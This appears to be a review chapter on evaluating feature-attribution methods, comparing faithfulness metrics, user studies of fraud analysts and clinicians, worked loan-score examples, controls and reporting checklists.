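Two attributions can also disagree because they explain different outputs of the same model. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, therefore require every method in a comparison to explain the same scalar output. For example, the gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of its log-odds. If one method explained the probability and another the log-odds, confident predictions would have much less weight in the first method's average over many sentences than in the second's.

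In an October 2026 study, Xie and Al-Moubayed examined sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a language model's internal activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They trained two classifiers, or probes, to predict from 32,768 such features of GPT-2 whether a film review is positive. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. They then attributed each probe's output, before its conversion to a probability, to the features. When SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input used the same output and the same reference, their results for the linear probe agreed to within a millionth, as their formulas imply.

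The causal test changed a feature inside GPT-2 and, by design, measured a different output from the probe's: the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. This is a reasonable way to test whether attributions for a probe identify features that affect the language model's output. But a poor score does not show that SHAP explains the probe badly, because the probe may rely on features that don't affect GPT-2's preference between those words.

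In their main test, Xie and Al-Moubayed added a fixed amount to each of 116 features in turn. On the linear probe, the size of SHAP's average scores had a rank correlation of 0.256 with the size of the effects, but the scores' signs did not predict the effects' direction (correlation −0.054). The probe's raw weights predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.410. They conclude that importance and direction need separate tests.

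The failure on direction is simpler to explain for the linear probe. A feature's average SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activation in 2,000 evaluation sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference should be close to zero and its sign should be mostly due to chance. The test also concerns how sensitive the output is to a feature, which in a linear probe is the feature's weight rather than its contribution.

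On the small neural network, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but at most 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that they have identified what causes the language model's behavior.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew the cause of a change in sentiment. When they added a clause such as "it was wonderful", SHAP scored 0.792 at identifying the features whose activation changed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, it scored 0.520. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The added clauses may also have been an easier test, since they all had the same form and probably changed similar features.

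## Explanations meant to help people decide

A fraud analyst might see an attribution beside a risk score when deciding whether to approve or block a payment. When an explanation is used this way, the target quantity is the change in the user's decisions. The user might decide more accurately or faster. The user might also rely on the model more appropriately, following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

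How much an explanation helps someone decide depends partly on what that person already knows, so it can't be measured from the model and the attribution alone. A bar chart that highlights an odd shipping address helps an analyst who would have overlooked it, but not one who always checks the address first. Measuring the effect requires testing with people, which researchers seldom do. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) cites a review in which 97% of papers described explanations as serving users, though most did not include a user study.

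### Measuring a change in decisions

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define the value of an explanation through a decision task, which has a set of possible actions, an unknown state of the world and a utility for each combination. In their medical example, the unknown state is whether a patient has a disease, and the doctor chooses whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, and not doing one is worth a fixed amount in between. The value of an explanation to real users is then

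value = average utility of decisions with the explanation − average utility without it

where people see the case and the model's prediction either way.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation can't help an ideal decision-maker who already has the model's inputs and prediction. The explanation is computed from these, so it contains no further information about the patient. Real people can still benefit, because they overlook things and combine evidence badly. The benefit therefore depends on their shortcomings, which no one can identify by examining the attribution alone.

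Their framework also gives an upper limit on how much an explanation can help, before anyone runs a user study. The limit is the difference in score between ideal decisions based on each patient's data and the best single policy for all patients. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, they estimated this difference at about 0.12, an improvement of roughly 25%.

A fair test has to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, criticise a well-known study of five anaesthetists for not doing this. Doctors with a risk score and SHAP explanations anticipated low blood oxygen better than doctors with neither, so the score alone may have caused the improvement. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*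 (2026) describes a design that avoids this problem by revealing the prediction and the explanation in separate stages.

Accuracy can also stay the same while reliance changes. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Without explanations, a person accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. They make 80 correct decisions by accepting 72 right answers and rejecting 8 wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, which again gives 76 + 4 = 80 correct decisions, but they now accept 16 wrong answers instead of 12. Accepting wrong advice from a machine is called over-reliance or automation bias, and it matters most when the model's mistakes are the most harmful ones.

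### An audit of eight Shapley versions

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight definitions of the Shapley value in a study where 37 participants reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets. The datasets covered health risks in pregnancy, German consumer credit, income, home-equity loans and real card payments. The researchers trained a logistic regression and an ensemble of decision trees on each dataset.

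For each case, the bar chart showed the four largest Shapley values, with short sentences generated from them, such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants could also look up the raw data. They decided on the case, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The researchers randomised which version appeared, did not tell participants which one, and included cases with no explanation as a control. They trained neural networks to produce all eight kinds of Shapley value in the same way, so that differences in software would not affect the comparison.

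The analysis used mixed-effects regressions, which allow for differences between participants when estimating the effect of each version. It also controlled for the dataset, the model, the model's uncertainty and error on each case, and the participant's experience. The results are odds ratios, so an accuracy ratio of 1.19 means the odds of a correct decision were 1.19 times the odds without an explanation. Confidence ratios are also relative to the no-explanation cases. Clarity ratios can't be, so they are relative to the overall average.

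| How the version fills in absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 0.19 |
| Uniform random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 0.16 |
| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 0.16 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 0.16 |
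| Values that would change the prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| Cases with a chosen kind of output | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 0.18 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of higher confidence by about half. The version with zeros had the best deletion score but the worst clarity, and it made the typical decision 16% slower. The version that uses cases with a chosen kind of output had the best insertion score, 0.95, but people also found it confusing.

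Oliveira e Silva and colleagues then tested whether the automatic metrics could predict people's ratings case by case, with the same controls. None of the standard metrics was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

### How strong the audit's evidence is

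The audit didn't find an effect on accuracy, but it can't rule one out. For the version with the highest accuracy ratio, 1.19, the standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, they could be right anywhere from 77% to 87% of the time with one. The evidence of an effect on confidence is stronger, since the interval for the conditional version runs from about 1.2 to 2.0.

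Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe rising confidence without rising accuracy as a serious risk of automation bias. The warning is reasonable, but the audit's main results do not separately report whether people accepted more of the model's wrong answers, which is what over-reliance means. The case-by-case analysis shows that the metrics fail to predict how people rate explanations, but it did not test whether they predict correct decisions.

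Two of the three versions that raised confidence most were also the two that the neural networks approximated least accurately. For six versions, the network's top feature matched that of a slower, more exact calculation at least 80% of the time. They matched 63% of the time for the conditional version and 53% for the one based on values that would change the prediction. The researchers attribute the differences between versions to the definitions alone, which is doubtful for these two. A more worrying practical reading is that charts that often had the wrong feature at the top still made people more confident.

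All the data was tabular and all participants used the same interface, so the results may not hold for images, text or other interfaces. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts, and on four of the five datasets, fewer than one in seven participants said they knew the field. Several of the researchers work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, which is a reason for caution. However, the finding that explanations don't improve accuracy does little to promote the company, and the researchers have published the case-review measurements.

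The audit's advice is partly inconsistent. It recommends three versions for clarity (marginal, separately drawn marginal, and conditional), then warns against the conditional one because it inflates confidence. The conditional version's clarity ratio of 1.23 is also within the margin of error of the average. Only the separately drawn marginal version was clearly better than average on clarity, and its effect on confidence was small and uncertain. On this evidence, it is the best of the eight for someone who wants a clear chart, but not because it leads to better decisions.

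### Two earlier experiments on fraud review

Explanations have failed to improve decisions before. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with three professional analysts at an online retailer. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's risk score, and finally both with an explanation. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for decision trees. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under conditions closer to their real job.

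The first experiment used equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate transactions, while the second used the actual fraud rate of 15%. The second also let analysts pass a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague, and used 500 transactions per condition instead of 200 or 300. It added two placebos, one showing random features and the other showing features unrelated to fraud, such as the seconds in the timestamp.

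Its main measure was percent dollar regret, the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of the revenue from all legitimate transactions. With the researchers' weights, letting through a fraudulent $100 payment costs $300, and blocking a legitimate $100 payment costs $80. These amounts include long-term effects, such as attracting more fraud or losing a customer.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Time, 2022 | Regret, 2022 |
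|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 11.6% |
| With random features | | | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | | | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

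In the 2021 experiment, explanations seemed to recover much of the accuracy that analysts lost when they saw the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. In the second experiment, the explanations slowed the analysts down without significantly changing accuracy or regret, and the placebos did about as well as the real explanations.

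The table also shows why the choice of measure matters. LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest regret of any condition, although neither difference was significant. At a fraud rate of 15%, approving every transaction would be right about 85% of the time. That is more accurate than the analysts were in any condition, but it would stop no fraud.

With only three analysts, neither experiment provides much evidence about analysts in general. Both also used a fixed order of conditions, so practice could have affected the results. But practice normally makes people faster, so it can't easily explain why the analysts slowed down when the explanations appeared.

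### Automatic scores and human performance

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared automatic metrics directly with people's performance. They asked 320 non-experts to judge whether an image classifier's label was right. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the model's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

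On everyday ImageNet photographs, people were right 72.4% of the time with the model's confidence alone, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 76.1% with the similar photographs. On dog breeds, they were right 61.7% of the time with confidence alone and 60.6% with Grad-CAM. A heatmap from a separate program that finds the most prominent object did about as well as Grad-CAM on both sets, although it contained no information about the classifier.

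The test deliberately included many photographs that the classifier got wrong, some of them altered to fool it. When Nguyen and colleagues used only natural photographs and weighted them by how common each kind was, the ImageNet results improved, and people with heatmaps, including the one from the separate program, were 6 to 8 percentage points more accurate than the classifier alone. Seeing the confidence score without any heatmap accounted for about half of that gain.

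They also compared users' accuracy with three localisation metrics, including the Pointing Game, for Grad-CAM and another heatmap method. The correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. Such weak correlations are unsurprising, because a map scores well on these metrics by highlighting the object, which people can usually find without help. Localisation metrics measure plausibility, so we can infer little from this result about faithfulness metrics.

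Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested a faithfulness metric in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people to learn how a classifier behaves from 15 example images, with or without attributions, and then predict its output for new images. The tests didn't include attributions, so people had to apply what they had learned.

Attributions helped on two of the three tasks. In the first, a classifier told huskies from wolves by relying on the background. People who had studied Grad-CAM maps eventually predicted its output 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people without attributions. On a task with two families of leaves, the best result was 86.3% with SmoothGrad, compared with 78.6% without attributions. On the third task, which involved two species of fox, no method helped significantly.

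The most useful method depended on the task. The plain gradient was one of the two least useful methods for the huskies and wolves, but tied for the most useful for the leaves. Deletion scores did not predict usefulness, and some methods with good scores were among the least helpful. This comparison is rough, though, because there were only six methods per task.

Colin and colleagues suggest that the attributions failed on the foxes because a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for. Someone can see that the ears matter without knowing whether the classifier is responding to pointed ears or round ones. Their finding that attributions were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike supports this explanation. Making a heatmap more faithful would not fix this.

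### What faithfulness can be expected to predict

Defenders of faithfulness metrics can fairly reply that these metrics were not designed to predict usefulness. An attribution can do well on a deletion test whether or not it helps the people who read it. Criticizing the test for failing to predict clarity repeats the mistake of criticizing the gradient for a poor deletion score. Developers still need faithful attributions when they want to know which features drive a model.

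But even according to the reply, a good faithfulness score is not evidence that an explanation helps anyone. People who promote an attribution method by saying that doctors or analysts need explanations have to show separately that the method helps them.

Faithfulness can still affect usefulness, even if the metrics don't predict usefulness well. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 people and a simulated classifier that sorted line charts into two classes. Because the researchers had designed the classifier, they knew which part of each chart it used. Each group of participants saw a highlighted region that overlapped with that part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the classifier's decisions on 20 more without feedback.

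People were less accurate with 70% or 55% overlap than with full overlap. Accuracy didn't fall further between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A seriously wrong explanation can harm understanding, but a small improvement in faithfulness may make no difference to users. This is better evidence about faithfulness than the comparison by Colin and colleagues, because only the correctness of the highlighting varied, while the attribution methods they compared also differed in how complex the maps looked.

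Even with fully correct highlighting, only some of the participants predicted the classifier well. It is also uncertain whether predicting a model helps people make their own decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that few jobs involve predicting a model's output, and cite an experiment in which how well people did this did not indicate how well they would do at a real task.

### Studies that found a benefit

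Explanations have improved decisions in some recent studies, but these tested other kinds of explanation. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which 48 people made parole decisions. When graphics showed them how the AI system was biased, their decisions were fairer than with unexplained AI advice or no advice. A larger share of their positive decisions was also correct. The graphics did not significantly reduce automation bias, and they made the system harder to use.

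*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) concerns people who report illegal online content and have to identify the law it breaks. The experiment compared conventional explanations with "evaluative AI", in which the system gives evidence for and against different answers instead of justifying a single answer. Wrong AI output reduced people's accuracy less with the evaluative approach. When the AI was right, accuracy did not differ reliably between the evaluative approach (82.0%) and conventional explanations (86.7%). Decisions took longer with the evaluative approach, with a median of 236 seconds instead of 204.

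These explanations may have worked because each addressed a specific mistake that people were likely to make. One warned them about bias, and the other gave them reasons to doubt a wrong answer. A chart of Shapley values explains the model's score whether the score is right or wrong, and users must work out for themselves how to act on it. This account fits the fact-checking studies cited in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), in which attributions and examples had little effect on how well people judged claims but could lead them to rely on demonstrably wrong advice.

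Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions that found no significant improvement from explanations overall. That result averages over many tasks and types of explanation, so explanations could still help in some settings and do harm in others.

### Confidence and satisfaction

Confidence and satisfaction are much easier to measure than decision quality, because researchers only have to ask. But both can rise even when decisions don't improve. In the 2022 fraud experiment, analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions when they had only the model's score and 36% when they also had LIME explanations, yet regret was highest with LIME. Despite their higher stated confidence, they still passed about as many transactions to senior colleagues as they had with the score alone.

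The same analysts could somewhat tell good explanations from bad ones. When they saw the random or irrelevant features, they reported less confidence and rated the information as much poorer. However, their decisions were no worse, so their ratings did not indicate how well they were deciding. In the line-chart experiment, people's ratings were related to their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. Users rarely know whether an explanation is correct, so they can't tell when to trust their own impression of it.

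Ratings can be informative about simpler things, such as speed. In the 2021 fraud experiment, the analysts were least likely to say that LIME had sped up their decisions, and LIME was in fact the slowest of the three explanation methods.

People often prefer explanations for their plausibility rather than their faithfulness. Stefanowski describes a survey with 148 responses in which people chose the best explanations of how a network recognised animals in photographs. Their choices were strongly related to the features they expected to see. For instance, they favoured one method when they thought an elephant's trunk should matter and another when they thought a tiger's stripes should. Stefanowski warns against simple satisfaction questionnaires and recommends pilot studies and questions that check the accuracy of people's answers.

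People's confidence in their decisions is useful if it is higher for correct decisions than for wrong ones, because a supervisor can then recheck the decisions they were less confident about. An explanation that makes people equally confident in every decision would raise average confidence but leave the supervisor unable to tell which decisions to recheck. Researchers who measure confidence should therefore report it separately for correct and wrong decisions.

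## How to check that a metric fits the explanation's goal

Practitioners often choose an explanation method for convenience. *Position* reports a 2026 survey of 43 researchers and practitioners, 34 of whom had used methods that explain a model after training. Of those 34, who could give several reasons, 52.9% chose their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47.1% because it was popular, and 29.4% because rigorous research supported it. To check the results, 44.1% compared explanations with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility, and 35.3% used a quantitative metric. Nearly a quarter did not check correctness, and 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

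The survey had only 34 respondents, about 70% of whom worked in academia. The published results don't include "it answered my question" among the reasons for choosing a method, so the survey can't show how often people choose on that basis. Research papers don't make it easy to choose a method this way. *Position* also used a language model to classify the claims of 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve.

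The following procedure starts from the question and works towards the metric:

1. Write the question as a target quantity, with units.
2. List what the attribution method fixes: the output it explains, the reference input, whether signs and sizes count or only ranks, and whether it covers one input or many.
3. Find the attribution that gets the best score on the metric, and compare it with the target quantity.
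4. On a model with known answers, score the right answer to this question and the right answer to a rival question. The first must score better.
5. Score random, blank and model-independent attributions as controls, and vary the inputs and replacement values.
6. Check whether the metric predicts performance on the end task.
7. Report the results separately for each goal, without an overall average.

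### From a question to a target quantity

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the model

f = min(savings, 10) − debt

where savings and debt are in thousands of dollars. Each thousand in savings adds a point, up to a maximum of 10 points, and each thousand in debt takes one off. An applicant with savings of 15 and debt of 4 gets a score of 6. She might ask two questions about it:

- **What accounts for this score?** The target quantity is the number of points each feature adds or takes away, compared with having no savings and no debt. Savings add 10 points and debt takes away 4.
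- **What small change would raise it?** The target quantity is the change in score per thousand dollars when one feature changes by up to a thousand. This is 0 for savings and −1 for debt, so she should pay off some debt.

Her score is due to her savings, though saving more would not raise it. Both answers are exact, but the first is in points and the second is in points per thousand dollars.

When we write down the target quantity, we also have to specify how small a "small change" is. The applicant could lose 5,000 dollars of savings without affecting her score, but losing 6,000 would lower it by one point. A metric that changes savings by 6,000 dollars therefore measures something different from one that changes them by 1,000.

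### What the method fixes

The answer to the first question, "What accounts for this score?", depends on the reference input. Suppose the average applicant has savings of 12 and debt of 5, which gives a score of 5. Relative to this reference, our applicant's savings contribute nothing, because both applicants have more savings than the model counts. Her lower debt contributes 1 point, which is the whole difference between the two scores. The answer has changed from savings to debt, although the model and the applicant are the same.

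A chart of absolute values hides whether each feature raised or lowered the score. It would show 10 for savings and 4 for debt, as if both had raised the score. Averaging over applicants hides differences between them. The gradient for savings is 0 for an applicant with savings of 15 and 1 for an applicant with savings of 6, so the average of 0.5 describes neither applicant.

Sarpong and Commey suggest a similar check when two attribution methods disagree. The first step is to confirm that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features. The second is to compare their reference inputs and their definitions of an absent feature. The third is to estimate each method's approximation error by running it with a larger computing budget. The methods substantively disagree only if all of this matches. The gradient and the contributions in the loan example would fail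 this check because the gradient has no reference input.

### The attribution that gets the best score

The loan model has only two features, so we can find the best deletion score by trying both orders. Removing savings first takes the model's output from 6 to −4 and then to 0, for a deletion score of −2, the average of the last two values. Removing debt first takes the output to 10 and then to 0, for a deletion score of 5. Lower is better, so savings should come first.

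The test uses only the ranking, so (10, −4), (0, −1) and (1000, 999) all get this best score. The test therefore can't check whether savings account for 10 points.

Another test measures how well the attribution predicts the fall in the score when we set savings to zero, debt to zero, or both. The actual falls are 10, −4 and 6, where −4 means that removing the debt raises the score. Only the attribution (10, −4) predicts all three, so the best-scoring attribution is the target quantity of the first question.

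For a larger model, least squares gives the attribution with the best infidelity score, and a beam search can look for the ranking that scores best on a deletion test. The search may miss the best ranking, but if it finds an attribution that scores better than the target quantity and differs from it in ways that matter to the question, the metric doesn't fit the explanation's goal.

### The right answers to two questions

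We can test a metric on attributions that we know to be exact, so that approximation errors can't affect the result. The table below shows scores for the applicant with savings of 15 and debt of 4. It compares the exact contributions, the exact gradient, and a blank attribution that gives both features zero. Lower is better in every row, and the last two rows show mean squared errors.

| Test | Contributions (10, −4) | Gradient (0, −1) | Blank (0, 0) |
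|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, ranked by absolute value | −2 | 5 | depends on how ties are broken |
| Deletion, ranked by signed value | −2 | −2 | depends on how ties are broken |
| Predicting the effect of removing savings, debt or both | 0 | 66.7 | 50.7 |
| Predicting the effect of raising each feature by one unit | 0.22 | 0 | 0.5 |

To make the comparisons in the last two rows fair, we have to convert the units. For the removal test, we multiply the gradient by the amount removed, which predicts a fall of 0 for savings and −4 for debt. For the one-unit test, we divide each contribution by the feature's distance from zero, which gives 0.67 for savings and −1 for debt. The contributions still do worse on the one-unit test, because they predict that more savings would raise the score.

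The removal test therefore fits the first question, and the one-unit test fits the second. Deletion by signed value can't distinguish the two attributions for any applicant who has both savings and debt, because it removes savings first under both. The contribution of savings is always positive and that of debt is always negative, while the gradient is 0 or 1 for savings and −1 for debt.

This check works only if the two right answers differ. For an applicant with savings of 6 and debt of 4, dividing each feature's contribution by that feature's distance from zero gives the gradient, so neither prediction test could distinguish the two answers.

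### Ready-made models with known answers

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) present a software package for testing attribution methods on models with known behaviour. It generates tabular data, images and text. For the tabular data, they set the weights of small neural networks by hand, so they know how each network computes its output. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, such as one feature cancelling another.

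Lee and colleagues obtained the correct answers by replacing inputs with a reference value, usually zero. These answers therefore measure contributions, and an exact gradient would not match many of them. Differentiating the same models would give a second set of answers that measures output sensitivity. Scoring both sets with a metric would show which question the metric fits.

The package can reveal real errors as well as differences in goals. In one test, a feature value of zero carries information, as a heart rate of zero would. Gradient times input had an error of 11.9, while Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had none. Gradient times input multiplies by the feature's value, so it always gives a feature with the value zero no credit. Because the method is meant to measure contributions, this is a real error and not a difference in goals.

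Another test revealed a mistake in Captum, a popular library of attribution methods. Some features raised the scores of all classes equally and so could not affect the predicted probabilities, but Captum's version of DeepLIFT gave them large attributions, with an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that the library applied a normalisation step when explaining probabilities, although DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended it for raw class scores. Using it as recommended reduced the error to zero.

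A known model doesn't always have a single right attribution. In one of the tests, a category decides how much weight another feature gets. Integrated Gradients had no error, while an estimate of the Shapley values had an error of 0.073. An exact Shapley value can give the category part of the credit for changing the weight, so the error may come from how the answer key divides credit. Before using such a test, one should check that the key divides credit between interacting features as the question requires.

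### Controls

Control attributions show what metric score is possible without any information about the model. The usual control is random numbers. Another is a blank attribution, which gives every feature the same number. A model-independent attribution uses only the input, such as the output of an edge detector for an image or a copy of the feature values for a table.

All three controls can get the best deletion score for the first loan applicant. A random ranking has an even chance of putting savings first. A blank attribution ties the two features, and software that breaks ties by column order will remove savings first if its column is first. Copying the feature values gives (15, 4), which also puts savings first. A good deletion score for this applicant is therefore no evidence that an attribution describes the model. Breaking ties at random and testing more applicants would make the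 test more informative.

A second applicant also shows that deletion by absolute value only seemed to fit the first question. With savings of 5 and debt of 8, the score is −3 and the contributions are 5 and −8. Ranking them by absolute value removes the debt first, which takes the score to 5 and then 0, an average of 2.5. Removing savings first would take it to −8 and then 0, an average of −4. A lower average counts as better, so the correct ranking gets the worse of the two possible results. That ranking did well for the first applicant only because her largest contribution by absolute value was positive.

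In 2023, Casper and colleagues used a blank image as a control in a benchmark of 16 attribution methods from Captum. They trained an image network to give a chosen answer whenever a small trigger appeared in the picture, so they knew what had caused its output. They then measured the average absolute difference between each attribution and a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but only one, from Zeiler and Fergus's 2013 paper, consistently beat the blank image.

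A blank image scores well on this metric because the trigger is small. Suppose the trigger covers 4 of 100 pixels. A blank image is wrong by 1 on those four pixels, so its average error is 0.04. An attribution that gives 1 to each trigger pixel and 0.05 to each of the others has a higher average error, 0.048, although anyone looking at it would see the trigger. An attribution that marks only one trigger pixel has a lower error than either, 0.03.

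An attribution that scores worse than the blank image may therefore still be useful, as Casper and colleagues recognise. The metric may penalise faint background values more than a person would. In the loan example, the gradient also does worse than the blank attribution on the removal test, although it exactly predicts the effect of removing the debt.

### Choosing among several metrics

Gevaert and colleagues propose four steps for choosing attribution methods when several metrics are available:

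1. Choose a control, usually random numbers.
2. Choose the metrics, either from the needs of the use case or from a pilot study. In a pilot study, keep metrics that rank the methods consistently across images and have low correlations with one another.
3. Test whether each method beats the control, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired scores without assuming that they follow a normal distribution.
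4. Compare the best methods in pairs, looking at the share of images on which each one wins.

They tried this on ImageNet photographs, with a pilot study of 64 images. They discarded metrics with Krippendorff's α below 0.3 and kept only one of any two metrics that were strongly correlated. Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP on most of the remaining metrics, but DeepSHAP won clearly on IROF, which removes whole segments, and on the number of pixels that must be removed to change the prediction.

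These steps work well for checking whether a difference between methods is larger than the noise, but a pilot study can't establish whether a metric fits the question. Metrics chosen for their low correlations are more likely to measure different quantities, so winning on most of them is not a good reason to choose a method. For someone who wants to know which regions the network needs, DeepSHAP's win on IROF matters more than Grad-CAM's larger number of wins. The pilot study is therefore most useful for choosing between metrics that have already passed the test with two right answers.

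Gevaert and colleagues also recommend deciding which replacement value makes sense before running the full benchmark. Trying several values, such as different random draws from the same data, is a useful check on the metric if they suit the question equally well. In the loan example, using the average applicant's values instead of zeros would change the question, so a different result would not mean the metric is unreliable.

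### Testing the metric on the end task

A metric can measure its target quantity well and still fail to predict whether an explanation is useful. *Position* recommends that researchers check that a property such as stability or sparsity helps with a particular task before using it as a substitute for testing people on that task. To do this, they would measure the metric and people's task performance for a range of attributions, including the controls and some deliberately damaged ones. The metric is a reasonable substitute if attributions with better scores also lead to better performance.

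For the second loan question, the end task might be advising applicants how to raise their scores. We can test the advice by following it and running the model again. Someone who reads the gradient would recommend paying off debt, which would add a point for each thousand dollars paid. Someone who sees that savings have the largest contribution might recommend saving more, which would add nothing for our first applicant.

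But another person might use the same contributions differently and recommend reducing whatever has the most negative contribution. That person would also recommend paying off debt, which in this model is always good advice for an applicant who has debt. So contributions can be good enough for this task if people read them the right way, even though they answer a different question. An end-task test should therefore specify how people will see and use the numbers.

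People's ratings can't replace this test, because ratings need controls too. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared people who practised with an AI agent under three conditions: no explanations, placebo explanations, or explanations they could act on. The groups' ratings did not differ significantly on satisfaction with the practice, satisfaction with the agent, or the explanatory power of its explanations, though with only 29, 32 and 35 respondents in the groups, real differences could have gone undetected. Even so, a researcher who had surveyed only the group with actionable explanations could not have known that the other two groups gave similar ratings.

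### Reporting the results

Averaging the ranks across all tests would undo most of this work. On the four tests of the loan model, the contributions rank ahead of the gradient twice, tie once and lose once, so their average rank is 1.375, compared with 1.625 for the gradient. Their average is better only because three of the four tests involve removing features. Someone who used the average to choose an attribution for advising applicants would wrongly pick the contributions.

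The results are easier to use when they are grouped by question:

| Question | Suitable test | Contributions | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| What accounts for this score, compared with zero savings and zero debt? | Predicting the effect of removal | exact | wrong about savings |
| What change of up to 1,000 dollars would raise it? | Predicting the effect of a one-unit change | wrong about savings | exact |

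In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for reporting attribution studies, which they describe as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. It asks researchers to state:

1. the model and the output it explains
2. what counts as a feature, and how the display transforms the numbers
3. the reference input or distribution
4. the definition of an absent feature, or the distribution of altered inputs
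5. the path or sampling scheme
6. which axioms the method satisfies
7. the approximation error, sample size and random seeds
8. the result of a randomisation check
9. at least one metric of faithfulness and one of stability (the summary table asks for only one of the two)
10. known weaknesses that apply to the setting

The first seven items cover what the method fixes, in more detail than most papers do. But a study can satisfy the whole checklist with a metric that doesn't fit its question, because the item on metrics doesn't cover what the metric rewards.

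Sarpong and Commey's own example seems to have this problem. They use marginal Shapley values, relative to 1,000 reference applicants, to explain a credit-risk model made of decision trees. As evidence of faithfulness, they give an infidelity of 0.012 under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Noise that small mainly tests output sensitivity, while Shapley values measure contributions. A decision tree's output changes in steps, so a little noise often leaves it unchanged, and an attribution of zero to every feature might score well too. They give no control score, so we can't tell whether 0.012 is good.

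*Position* has a shorter, five-item checklist that comes closer to closing this gap. The items are a precise definition of the goal, claims that an experiment could refute, faithfulness tests that match the goal, a concrete application, and an evaluation with users in the intended setting. The two checklists complement each other because the longer one makes an attribution reproducible and the shorter one covers whether the evidence is relevant. A study should also report its control scores and the attribution that gets the best score on each metric.

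### Models without known answers

The hardest step to apply to a realistic model is scoring the right answer, because nobody knows what the right answer is. Training a network on data with a known rule does not solve this, since the network may learn a different rule. Lee and colleagues trained networks on the same data they had used for their handcrafted ones, and found that attribution errors were usually larger for the trained networks. Some of the difference may have come from the trained networks' own mistakes. In the test where a zero carried information, their predictions had an average squared error of 1.1, so the answer key did not exactly describe what they computed.

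Their image tests are ambiguous for the same reason. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer to recognise shapes on backgrounds that gave no clue to the answer. The attributions placed about 95% of their weight on the shape for the convolutional network, but only about 70% for the transformer. The test can't show whether the attribution methods work less well on transformers or the transformer really used the background more.

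A method can also look worse on a handcrafted model than on a realistic one. When one feature cancelled another, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the handcrafted networks and 0.060 on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many neurons, so the gradient is less likely to vanish.

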